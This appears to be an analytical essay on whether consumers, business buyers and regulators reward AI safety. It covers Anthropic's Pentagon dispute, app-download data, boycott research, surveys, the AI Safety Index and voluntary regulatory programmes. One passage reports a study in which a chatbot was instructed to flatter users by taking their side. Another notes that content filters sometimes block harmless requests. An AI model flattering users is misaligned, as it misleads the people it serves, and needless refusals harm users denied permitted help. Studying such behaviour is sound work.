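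Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and Clearinghouse's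 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists the case as ongoing that month.

### What the app figures measured

Consumers reacted much faster than the courts. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. New US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13%. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and it became the top free app in Apple's US App Store.

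These are changes from one day to the next, so they don't show how many people were involved. The table applies each change to a hypothetical starting figure of 10,000.

| Measure | Change in one day | If the figure had been 10,000 before |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, Saturday | +295% | 39,500 |
| ChatGPT downloads, Saturday | −13% | 8,700 |
| Claude downloads, Friday | +37% | 13,700 |
| Claude downloads, Saturday | +51% on Friday's figure | about 20,700 |

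ChatGPT uninstalls almost quadrupled and Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days. But a 295% rise could mean 395 uninstalls instead of 100, or 395,000 instead of 100,000. Very few of an app's users delete it on a normal day, so nearly all of them may remain even after a fourfold increase. The 13% fall in ChatGPT's downloads might represent more people than the rise in uninstalls, because a popular app usually gains far more users in a day than it loses. Saturdays may also differ from Fridays for reasons unrelated to politics, and a comparison with earlier Saturdays would account for that.

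Uninstalls are also a poor measure of lost business, because deleting the app does not cancel a subscription and people can still use ChatGPT in a web browser. Some may have deleted the app in anger and reinstalled it a week later. Apple's chart reflects recent downloads rather than total users, so an app can lead it for days while remaining much smaller than its rival.

The organisers of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, claimed 2.5 million participants, a count that included people who had only shared the campaign online. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if every participant had quit, it would have lost about 0.3% of its weekly users.

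That comparison could understate the financial damage, because paying subscribers are worth more to OpenAI than free users. The company reported roughly 50 million paying subscribers that winter. It would have lost 5% of them if all 2.5 million participants had been subscribers and cancelled, or 0.5% if one in ten had. We can't tell from the campaign's total which figure is closer to the truth.

### Why people switched, and whether they stayed

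Users had reasons besides the Pentagon dispute to leave ChatGPT that month. QuitGPT began before the dispute peaked, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a large donation to a political group supporting President Trump and because US immigration enforcement was using OpenAI's technology. During the Super Bowl on 8 February, Anthropic ran advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots, which OpenAI was preparing to introduce. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, was also growing quickly and attracting people to the brand.

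Those causes had been present for weeks, so they explain a rising trend better than a sudden jump. Uninstalls jumped the day after OpenAI's announcement, which makes the deal the most likely trigger. Claude's 37% rise on the Friday is harder to attribute to the deal, because most of that day had passed before the deal became public. Amodei's refusal and the President's attack are more plausible causes. Some of the new users may have been curious about a company that had been in the headlines all week.

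The earlier causes probably made the reaction larger. People already annoyed about political donations needed only one more reason to leave, and those who had seen the advertisements knew of an alternative. The whole increase therefore shouldn't be attributed to public support for the two contract terms. Figures for Google's Gemini would help to separate the motives. Similar gains for Gemini and Claude would suggest that people were mainly leaving OpenAI, while a much larger gain for Claude would suggest that many were choosing Anthropic for what it had done.

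It is less clear whether the gains lasted. Anthropic said around the time of the surge that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. That total includes people who joined in January and early February, before most of the public had heard of the dispute, and it doesn't show how many stayed. A more useful figure would be the share of people who downloaded Claude that week and were still using or paying for it six months later, but neither company routinely publishes such figures. Anthropic's later growth can't replace them, because much of its revenue comes from businesses and programmers, who had other reasons to buy.

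Customers gained through a political controversy may not stay. In 2020 the head of Goya, an American food company, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy more. The marketing researchers Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. A chatbot may keep new customers better than a food brand does, because people get used to how it responds and store their work in it. The same attachment would also draw some former users back to ChatGPT.

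### Lost sales or a damaged name

Research on boycotts offers an explanation for why OpenAI changed its contract even if so few people left. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, says a boycott can hurt a company either by reducing sales or by attracting press coverage that damages its reputation with investors, employees and business partners.

King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that reputation mattered more than most organisers assume. The typical boycott had little effect on sales. Companies were more likely to give way when the press covered the boycott heavily, particularly if their reputations had already been declining. About a quarter of the boycotts that received national attention won some concession. His sample leaves out campaigns that no newspaper covered, so the success rate for all boycotts must be lower.

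OpenAI's amendment fits this pattern well. It came days after the deal, too soon for the company to know how many subscribers it would lose for good. Press coverage was intense, and a month of complaints about donations and advertising had already hurt OpenAI's image. Altman's explanation was also about how the deal looked. He may have been worried about the opinion of employees rather than customers, since a leading researcher is harder to replace than a subscriber. In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

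The fit does not prove that the boycott caused the change. Journalists, lawyers and OpenAI's own staff criticised the contract's wording, and they might have obtained the same amendment even if nobody had deleted the app. The uninstall figures probably helped by giving reporters a number for headlines.

King also examined 221 boycotts with Mary-Hunter McDonnell and found that companies responded by publicising more of their good works, especially when media coverage was heavy. Reputational pressure can lead companies to manage their image as easily as it can improve their conduct. OpenAI's response went beyond publicity by changing the terms of its Pentagon contract, which gave the company a written basis for objecting to misuse. The change remains a concession on paper until someone outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can see how the models are used.

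### A refusal and a retreat in the same week

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's pledge to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Four days later, Claude was the most downloaded free app in the United States, as consumers rewarded Anthropic for keeping a different safety commitment.

The press reported both decisions, so secrecy does not explain the difference. The refusal was easier to follow because it had a deadline, two named opponents and a choice that anyone could understand. To follow the policy change, readers had to know what an if-then commitment was and why a company might be unable to meet one. The refusal also affected people more directly. Somebody who worries about the government reading her messages has a personal reason to care about a limit on surveillance, while the benefits of a pause are spread across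 everyone and may never be visible.

Some of the new users may have known about both decisions and still preferred Anthropic. That would be reasonable, since the company had kept its word on surveillance and weapons at considerable risk, and its main rivals had never promised unconditionally to pause. But Anthropic could learn from the surge in downloads only that standing up to the Pentagon was popular, not whether anyone minded losing the pledge. A company that followed such signals would put its effort into commitments that attract good press, and could neglect technical ones that protect more people.

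Anthropic also kept these two limits when it stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and possibly much more, a test the old pledge never faced. That made the refusal a costly signal of its intentions, although the surge offset some of the cost. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April court order that quotes a trade publication, Digiday, on whether the lost $200 million "may turn out to be the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley". Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused, but the next company to defy a government will know that it might happen, so outsiders should read somewhat less into a second refusal than into the first.

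### When the buyer wants fewer limits

Governments can support safety through what they buy, for instance by requiring suppliers to publish their tests. In this case the US government used its buying power to remove a restriction. Consumers would find it hard to outweigh that buying power, as a rough calculation shows.

The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 417,000 new subscribers for the full two years to replace that revenue. If 1% of people who downloaded the app became such subscribers, that would take almost 42 million downloads. Anthropic could lose much more from the designation. It told the court in San Francisco that, if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars.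 To make up $2 billion a year, it would need more than eight million new subscribers.

Those were the company's own estimates, made in a lawsuit in which it had reason to stress the harm, and Amodei had publicly said that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. But some damage was already visible by then. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. While individuals were downloading Claude to show support, some companies wanted to stop working with Anthropic because they depended on federal contracts and could not risk taking sides.

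Consumer support may have weakened Anthropic's position in court. When the Washington judges refused in April to suspend the designation, they cited Amodei's remark to staff that Claude had reached second place in the App Store as evidence that the company had gained from its refusal. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some losses it could never recover, but refused because they thought the harm to one company weighed less than judicial interference with the military during a war. Their use of the App Store ranking is still awkward for supporters of consumer action, because the more they offset a company's losses, the less urgent its case for legal protection looks.

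The reason the government punished Anthropic matters for other companies. If Lin is right that the government objected mainly to the publicity, a company that quietly declined the same terms might have lost only the contract. But consumers can reward only what they hear about, and on Lin's account the public statement that won Anthropic its new users also provoked the blacklist. If the Washington majority is right, the refusal alone was enough to provoke the blacklist, so staying quiet would not have helped.

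The Pentagon had a milder option than designating Anthropic a supply risk. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Even critics of Anthropic's limits could accept that. The designation does more harm than a lost sale because it pressures other customers to leave as well. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between meeting the Secretary's demands and being labeled a security threat.

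The government's power was also limited, because it still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, while the designation was in dispute, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, its new model with advanced cybersecurity skills. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because it had many customers outside government and officials did not want to do without its product. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the military would have neither advantage, and could not expect a weekend of increased app downloads to keep it in business.

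## Can customers judge which AI company is safer, and will they pay for it?

The people who downloaded Claude in February were reacting to a week of headlines. Customers can reward safety the rest of the time only if they can tell which company is safer and enough of them are willing to give up something for it, such as money or convenience.

### Whom users trust

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) is a June survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-analytics firm, and the study is market research rather than an assessment of safety. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Google's Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

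Claude did much better on trust. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. But people who ranked Claude at all may already have thought better of it than most. Only 41% of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. This 35-point gap was larger than ChatGPT's 24-point gap.

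Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use, but acknowledges that people who already trust it may be more likely to try it. Either way, using an assistant is a poor way to judge how safe its maker is. A user can learn from conversations whether Claude gives good answers and admits mistakes, but not how well Anthropic protects its model weights or how thoroughly it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons.

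Users may count a safeguard against a company. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology forums and professional networks. The two most common complaints were invented answers and content filtering. Reducing invented answers would please users and make the product safer. Less filtering might also please them but remove a protection, though some filters block harmless requests and protect nobody.

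Awan and colleagues also asked people to rate nine reasons for choosing an assistant, including answer quality, speed and value for money. Safety was not among them, so the survey can't show how much it matters to respondents. But 82% of those who gave full details already used at least two assistants, which suggests that engaged users could switch easily if they had a reason.

### How an experiment puts a price on privacy

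Zou then estimated what people would pay for better treatment of their data. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, and could refuse both. The plans differed at random in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

The random differences make it possible to separate the effect of each feature from the effect of price. Zou assumes that a plan's appeal, *U*, is the sum of those effects and a random element, *ε*:

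*U* = *β*₁ × review + *β*₂ × training + *β*₃ × sponsorship + *β*₄ × price + *ε*

Each *β* measures how strongly a feature, or an extra dollar, attracts people or puts them off. Dividing *β*₁ by *β*₄ gives the price rise that would put people off as much as human review does. Each extra dollar a month lowered the chance that someone would choose a plan by about one percentage point, while keeping human reviewers out raised it by 11.6 points. Keeping them out was therefore worth $11.20 a month on Zou's exact figures. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month and avoiding training $2.97. For highly sensitive conversations, avoiding human review was worth more, at $15.24.

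These sums probably overstate what people would spend, because people offer more when the money is hypothetical. The three protections add up to $20.63 a month, about the price of an ordinary subscription, yet only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou treats the figures as relative values rather than market prices, and they are more useful for showing that people object much more to human readers than to training.

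Ignorance may explain part of the gap between what people say and what they do. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant was trained on them. Those who knew used 0.34 more privacy tools, out of five, than similar users who did not know. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. People who want privacy may be more likely to look up the policy, so informing everyone might achieve less than the comparison suggests.

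All three features in the experiment benefit the person who pays for them. Zou did not ask what anyone would pay for tests or filters that protect strangers.

### Why each customer underpays for shared protection

A company that prevents a large accident protects people who have never bought its product as well as its customers. Suppose a safeguard costs the company $50 million a year and removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would cost 100 million people $2,000 each. The accident would do $200 billion of damage, so the safeguard prevents $200 million of damage a year on average. If the company has 10 million subscribers, all of them among the people at risk, it would have to charge each one another $5 a year to pay for the safeguard.

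| Who | Average benefit per year | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| One subscriber | $2 | $5 |
| All 10 million subscribers | $20 million | $50 million |
| The other 90 million people at risk | $180 million | Nothing |
| Everyone | $200 million | $50 million |

The safeguard is worth four times its cost, but subscribers who cared only about themselves would vote against it, because each would pay $5 for a benefit of $2.

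In practice a subscriber has even less reason to pay, because she controls only her own $5. If enough other people pay, the company builds the safeguard and she is safe without contributing. If they don't, her $5 is not enough to build it. Economists call such a safeguard a public good, and they call letting others pay for it free-riding.

Concern for other people can change the result. The subscriber's $5 is her share of a safeguard that provides $20 of protection for every subscriber who pays. If she valued a dollar of protection for a stranger at more than 25 cents, she would find the $5 worth paying. Some customers probably value it that highly, and the people who left ChatGPT over military surveillance may have been among them. But she would also need to believe that the company would spend her money on the safeguard and that the safeguard would work.

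A customer who pays to keep human reviewers from reading her conversations gets the whole benefit herself. Demand for privacy is therefore weak evidence that customers would pay to prevent a catastrophe, since most of that benefit would go to other people.

### What labels can do

A label could show customers protections they cannot see for themselves. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would pay for a label that showed privacy protections.

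The 610 participants used a mock online shop. They earned 20 coins for a standard basket of products or 35 for a basket chosen by AI, and 50 coins were worth a dollar. To use the AI, they had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller whose pricing software would then charge them 30 coins more. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. For comparison, a separate group risked a random 30-coin surcharge instead of a leak.

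When people knew the exact odds, about half used the AI, whether they risked a surcharge or a leak of their age, gender and income. When they knew only a range for the odds, 56% of those who risked a surcharge used it, but only 34% of those who risked a leak. Vague information about the privacy risk therefore led fewer people to use the AI. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a careful company has a commercial reason to publish precise figures about its risks.

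Participants then bid for a label that would rule out leaks in a second round. A computer drew a price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. People do best by bidding what the label is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they buy but not how much they pay. In money alone, the label was worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets. People who had used the AI in the first round bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had not bid 13.6.

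Erlei and colleagues interpret the bids as strong demand for transparency. However, people who faced only the surcharge bid about as much to avoid it as the others bid to avoid leaks, so most of the demand may have come from a dislike of uncertain losses. The average bid, about 30 cents, was also close to the middle of the permitted range, where people who are unsure often settle. The clearest sign that privacy itself mattered is that people who learned their data had leaked later raised their bids by roughly three coins, while those who learned they had to pay the surcharge did not.

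The label in the experiment was also always accurate. Real labels are less reliable. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found discrepancies between Apple's privacy labels for apps and the apps' actual policies. An AI company that wrote its own safety label could similarly overstate how safe it is.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The team had instructed the chatbot to take the participant's side. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

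The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and people's stated likelihood of using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends. The warnings could still have had a slight benefit, because the margin of error on how far people thought they had been in the right extends beyond the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

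A warning of this kind does little for people who keep using a flattering chatbot, but it might still give the company a reason to correct the flattery if it makes people less likely to return. However, Ibrahim and colleagues measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they switched to another chatbot.

### The AI Safety Index

Published ratings are meant to do for companies what labels do for products. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in up to six areas, using 37 indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on the American scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

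| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
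| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The "current harms" area includes scores on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use. The "existential safety" area covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud rank below Meta overall but above it on current harms, so a buyer worried about one kind of harm should look at the grade for that area.

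The top three companies differ little on the largest risks, where they received D+, D+ and D. One reviewer described companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on such risks are marginal. A customer who chooses Anthropic for its overall C+ is therefore choosing it mainly for its openness, governance and record on present harms.

The Index is also limited by its evidence. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify what companies tell it or assess how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose those protections. The problem may be getting worse, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm their claims. The study that scored the White House pledges had the same top three companies, but it also had the same weakness,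 so both rankings could overrate companies that write well about safety.

Reviewers may weigh the indicators within each area as they see fit, which lets them use their expertise but makes it harder to explain why a company received a particular grade. The report also contains careless mistakes. The text gives OpenAI a C+ overall where the table gives a C, and puts the highest grade for existential safety at C− where the table has D+. Neither mistake changes the order of the companies.

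Critics can fairly question the institute's neutrality. A company earns credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement, which the institute had recruited public figures to sign, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. With equal weights, these two indicators would make up only about 3% of the overall score, although the questionnaire answers can also earn credit elsewhere. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are prominent advocates on AI risk. Their views could lower every company's grade for existential safety, but would not obviously favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

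Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights for anyone to use. It said that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. That is a reasonable defence against low marks for missing product safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, which an open developer could write as easily as a closed one.

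### Do the grades change anything?

The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half the companies now answer it. Five did so for the July edition, but *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported that five had also answered for the previous one. Meta has since joined and xAI has dropped out.

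The scores show little improvement. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. All three scored slightly lower seven months later. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, from 1.10 to 1.32. The comparison is rough because the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use and appointed a new reviewer, so a company could have kept up its safety work and still lost marks.

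Whistleblowing policies, which tell employees how to report dangers and protect those who do, are a more promising case. According to the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only OpenAI had published its full policy, and only after journalists revealed that it restricted what former staff could say. A year later, Anthropic had published its policy too. The Index may have helped, but so may *Call on AI Companies*, an open campaign that was pressing the same companies to publish such policies.

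There is less evidence that buyers react to the grades. Anthropic has the highest grade and Google is third, but more than three times as many people in Zou's survey use Gemini as their main assistant as use Claude. Market share depends on many other things, so a good grade could still win some customers. Comparing sales before and after each edition might reveal such an effect, particularly for a company whose grade changed sharply, as xAI's did.

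### What business customers ask for

Businesses have more bargaining power than individuals. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reports that business customers provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them have contracts above $1 million a year. A customer of that size can ask for test results in confidence or write conditions into its contract, while an individual can only accept the standard terms or leave.

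Businesses mostly want useful work at a reasonable price. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform* cites a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). These figures show how buyers measure results, not how they choose suppliers. In the analyst firm's own judgement, buyers are also paying more attention to reliability and security. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's commercial lead largely to its early focus on businesses, but those businesses may not have chosen it for its safety framework.

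Contracts show more clearly what businesses insist on. US law requires hospitals to have a written agreement with any supplier that handles patient records for them, and the agreement must require the supplier to protect the records and report breaches. AI companies commonly promise in their standard business terms not to train on a customer's data without the customer's consent. In November 2023 OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its models' output and pay the costs, and Anthropic soon added a similar promise to its commercial terms.

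Some of these demands also protect the public. A hospital that insists on reliable answers protects its patients, who didn't choose the model. Tighter limits on staff access and stronger defenses against intruders can keep a customer's files private and make the model weights harder to steal, if the company applies them to both. Legal cover does much less for outsiders. It moves the cost of a copyright claim from the customer to the AI company, which gives the company some reason to avoid infringement but no reason to prevent a cyberattack on somebody else.

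Businesses have little reason to pay for other protections. A bank gains almost nothing from a filter that stops strangers from making biological weapons, and a drug company may lose time when the same filter blocks legitimate research. Both might prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did. The AI Safety Index, which businesses can use to compare suppliers, covers some of these protections, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

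The shared-benefit problem is smaller for large customers, but it doesn't disappear. In the earlier example, a bank that stood to suffer 1% of the damage would gain $2 million a year from the $50 million safeguard. The bank would have good reason to press for the safeguard, but not to pay for it alone. Only a customer that expected to bear more than a quarter of the damage would have reason to pay the full amount, and probably only a national government or a very large insurer could be in that position.

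## What do regulators offer companies that volunteer?

A national government may have reason to reward safeguards that no single customer would pay for, and the reward doesn't have to be money. The government can praise a company publicly, tell it in advance what will count as obeying the law, inspect it less often, or delay a stricter rule. A scheme that offers such rewards to companies that do more than the law requires is called a voluntary programme.

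Voluntary commitments can benefit both sides, because governments may take years to write a rule, and a company's engineers often know a cheaper way to reduce a risk than the rule would prescribe. But the government usually rewards the company first, by praising it or shelving the rule, and finds out later what it got in return.

### Cooperate first, punish later

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite advised regulators to cooperate with companies at first, punish those that abuse their trust, and cooperate again once those companies reform. Punishing every lapse makes cooperative companies hostile, so that they hide problems and fight in court, but relying only on persuasion lets selfish companies take advantage.

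*Responsive Regulation*, by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, followed by warning letters, fines and prosecution, with the loss of a licence at the top. Regulators can settle most cases through persuasion because companies know that harsher penalties can follow.

Suppose friendly treatment saves a company $2 million a year, and breaking its word once would save it $5 million. If the regulator always notices and then treats the company strictly for three years, the company loses $6 million, so it does better to keep its word. If the regulator notices only half the time, the expected loss falls to $3 million, which is less than the company saves by breaking its word.

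The approach therefore depends on detection and on having penalties of several sizes. If a regulator can only send a letter or close the business, companies will guess that it won't close them over an ordinary lapse. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that regulators who cooperate with companies for years may grow too close to them, so they wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in the negotiations.

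### How the threat of law sets the price

In 1998, the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled how much a voluntary deal can achieve. A regulator offers a polluting company a deal, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a rule. The company compares the cost of the deal with the cost of the rule multiplied by the chance that the rule passes.

For example, suppose that a law would require 100 units of safety work at $1 million each, and that it has a probability *q* of passing. Under a deal, the company can choose its own methods and do each unit for $800,000. It will agree to *a* units only if

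0.8*a* ≤ 100*q*,

so it accepts at most 125*q* units. If each unit is worth $2 million to the public, the deal produces a net benefit of $1.2 million per unit, compared with $1 million under the law. A regulator who counts both the public's benefits and the company's costs will therefore accept any deal with at least 83*q* units.

| Chance that the law passes | Average work if the regulator waits | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company accepts |
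|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 units | 0 units | 0 units |
| 20% | 20 units | 17 units | 25 units |
| 60% | 60 units | 50 units | 75 units |
| 80% | 80 units | 67 units | 100 units |

Raising the chance of a law from 20% to 60% triples what a voluntary agreement can deliver. The result also depends on who bargains better. A regulator that bargains well and has a serious threat could get as much as the law would have required, while one that bargains badly could settle for less than it would get on average by waiting for a law. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that voluntary agreements could turn out better or worse than legislation, depending on the threat and each side's bargaining power. A regulator can also offer a subsidy instead of a threat, but taxpayers then pay part of the cost.

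The model assumes that the company keeps its agreement. A regulator who gives up the threat when the company signs has no way left to enforce the deal, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the upper levels of the pyramid in place.

### Two American programmes

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies set their own targets, and the EPA gave participants public recognition but did not penalise them for missing their targets. About 1,300 of some 8,000 eligible companies joined. Total releases had halved by 1994.

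The programme did not cause all of that reduction. The baseline was set three years before the programme began, so the reduction includes cuts that companies made before anyone invited them to join. Companies that never joined also reduced their releases. The law was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

Economists disagree about how much the programme reduced releases once these problems are taken into account. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that the programme had significantly reduced their releases. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted the rest by their danger to health, and found no reduction in several major industries. Martina Vidovic and Khanna (2007) concluded that members' releases were already falling and that joining had made no difference.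 Xiang Bi and Khanna (2012) then compared individual plants and found an effect. The programme may have reduced releases, but by much less than the headline figure.

The threat of law complicates the comparison further. Congress ordered strict new standards for toxic air pollution in 1990. Khanna and Damon found that companies expecting to face those standards were more likely to join. This fits Segerson and Miceli's model, but the standards also gave those companies a reason to cut their releases whether or not they joined.

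Members of 33/50 may have received leniency as well as praise. Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) found that companies faced fewer inspections after joining, although the programme had not formally promised this. They also found that members reduced their pollution, so in this case the regulator may have gained something in return.

The EPA explicitly offered benefits in return for voluntary commitments through Performance Track, a programme that ran from 2000 to 2009. A factory or other site could join if it had a good record of obeying the law, a system for managing its environmental effects, and targets that went beyond legal requirements. Members could use the programme's logo, became a low priority for routine inspections, and in some cases could file fewer reports or store hazardous waste for longer. More than 500 sites belonged when the programme ended.

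In 2007 the EPA's inspector general checked 30 members and found that only two had met all their targets. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who studied the programme over several years, could not show that members performed better than similar sites outside it. Members differed more clearly in how keen their managers were to deal with regulators and local communities and to win recognition for doing so. The EPA wanted to identify environmental leaders, but the programme may have attracted the sites that most wanted recognition.

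Rewarding volunteers with fewer inspections is also awkward, because it encourages companies to make promises but makes it harder to detect when they break them. An AI regulator could avoid this by offering volunteers faster answers or simpler paperwork instead, and inspecting them as often as other companies.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has tied its voluntary programme for AI to a law. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks. The duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how a company can meet them. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Companies that decline to sign it must still obey the Act.

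The code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, signatories keep documentation about each model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. Under the copyright chapter, they respect website owners' machine-readable instructions not to copy their content. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

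Companies with such models promise to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission. They must assess the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and submit a report on each model before releasing it in the EU. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They must use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

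The European Commission offers legal certainty to companies that sign its code of practice. It checks signatories mainly against the code, whereas other companies must explain how else they comply with the law and can expect more requests for information. It may also take a company's commitments into account when setting a fine. It said that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Signing does not make a company immune from enforcement, though, and only formal European standards can create a legal presumption that it complies.

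OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. That objection deserves some weight, since a code that demands more than the law is not wholly voluntary if companies that don't sign face extra scrutiny. But Meta gave up only the Commission's preferred way of showing compliance, and its duties under the Act stayed the same.

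Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

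The Commission's options now resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with a cooperative first year at the bottom, formal requests in the middle, and fines and withdrawal from the market at the top. The threat behind the code is much stronger than the one behind 33/50, because the law has passed and only its enforcement is uncertain. A company that expects the Commission to avoid a confrontation will still take the threat less seriously.

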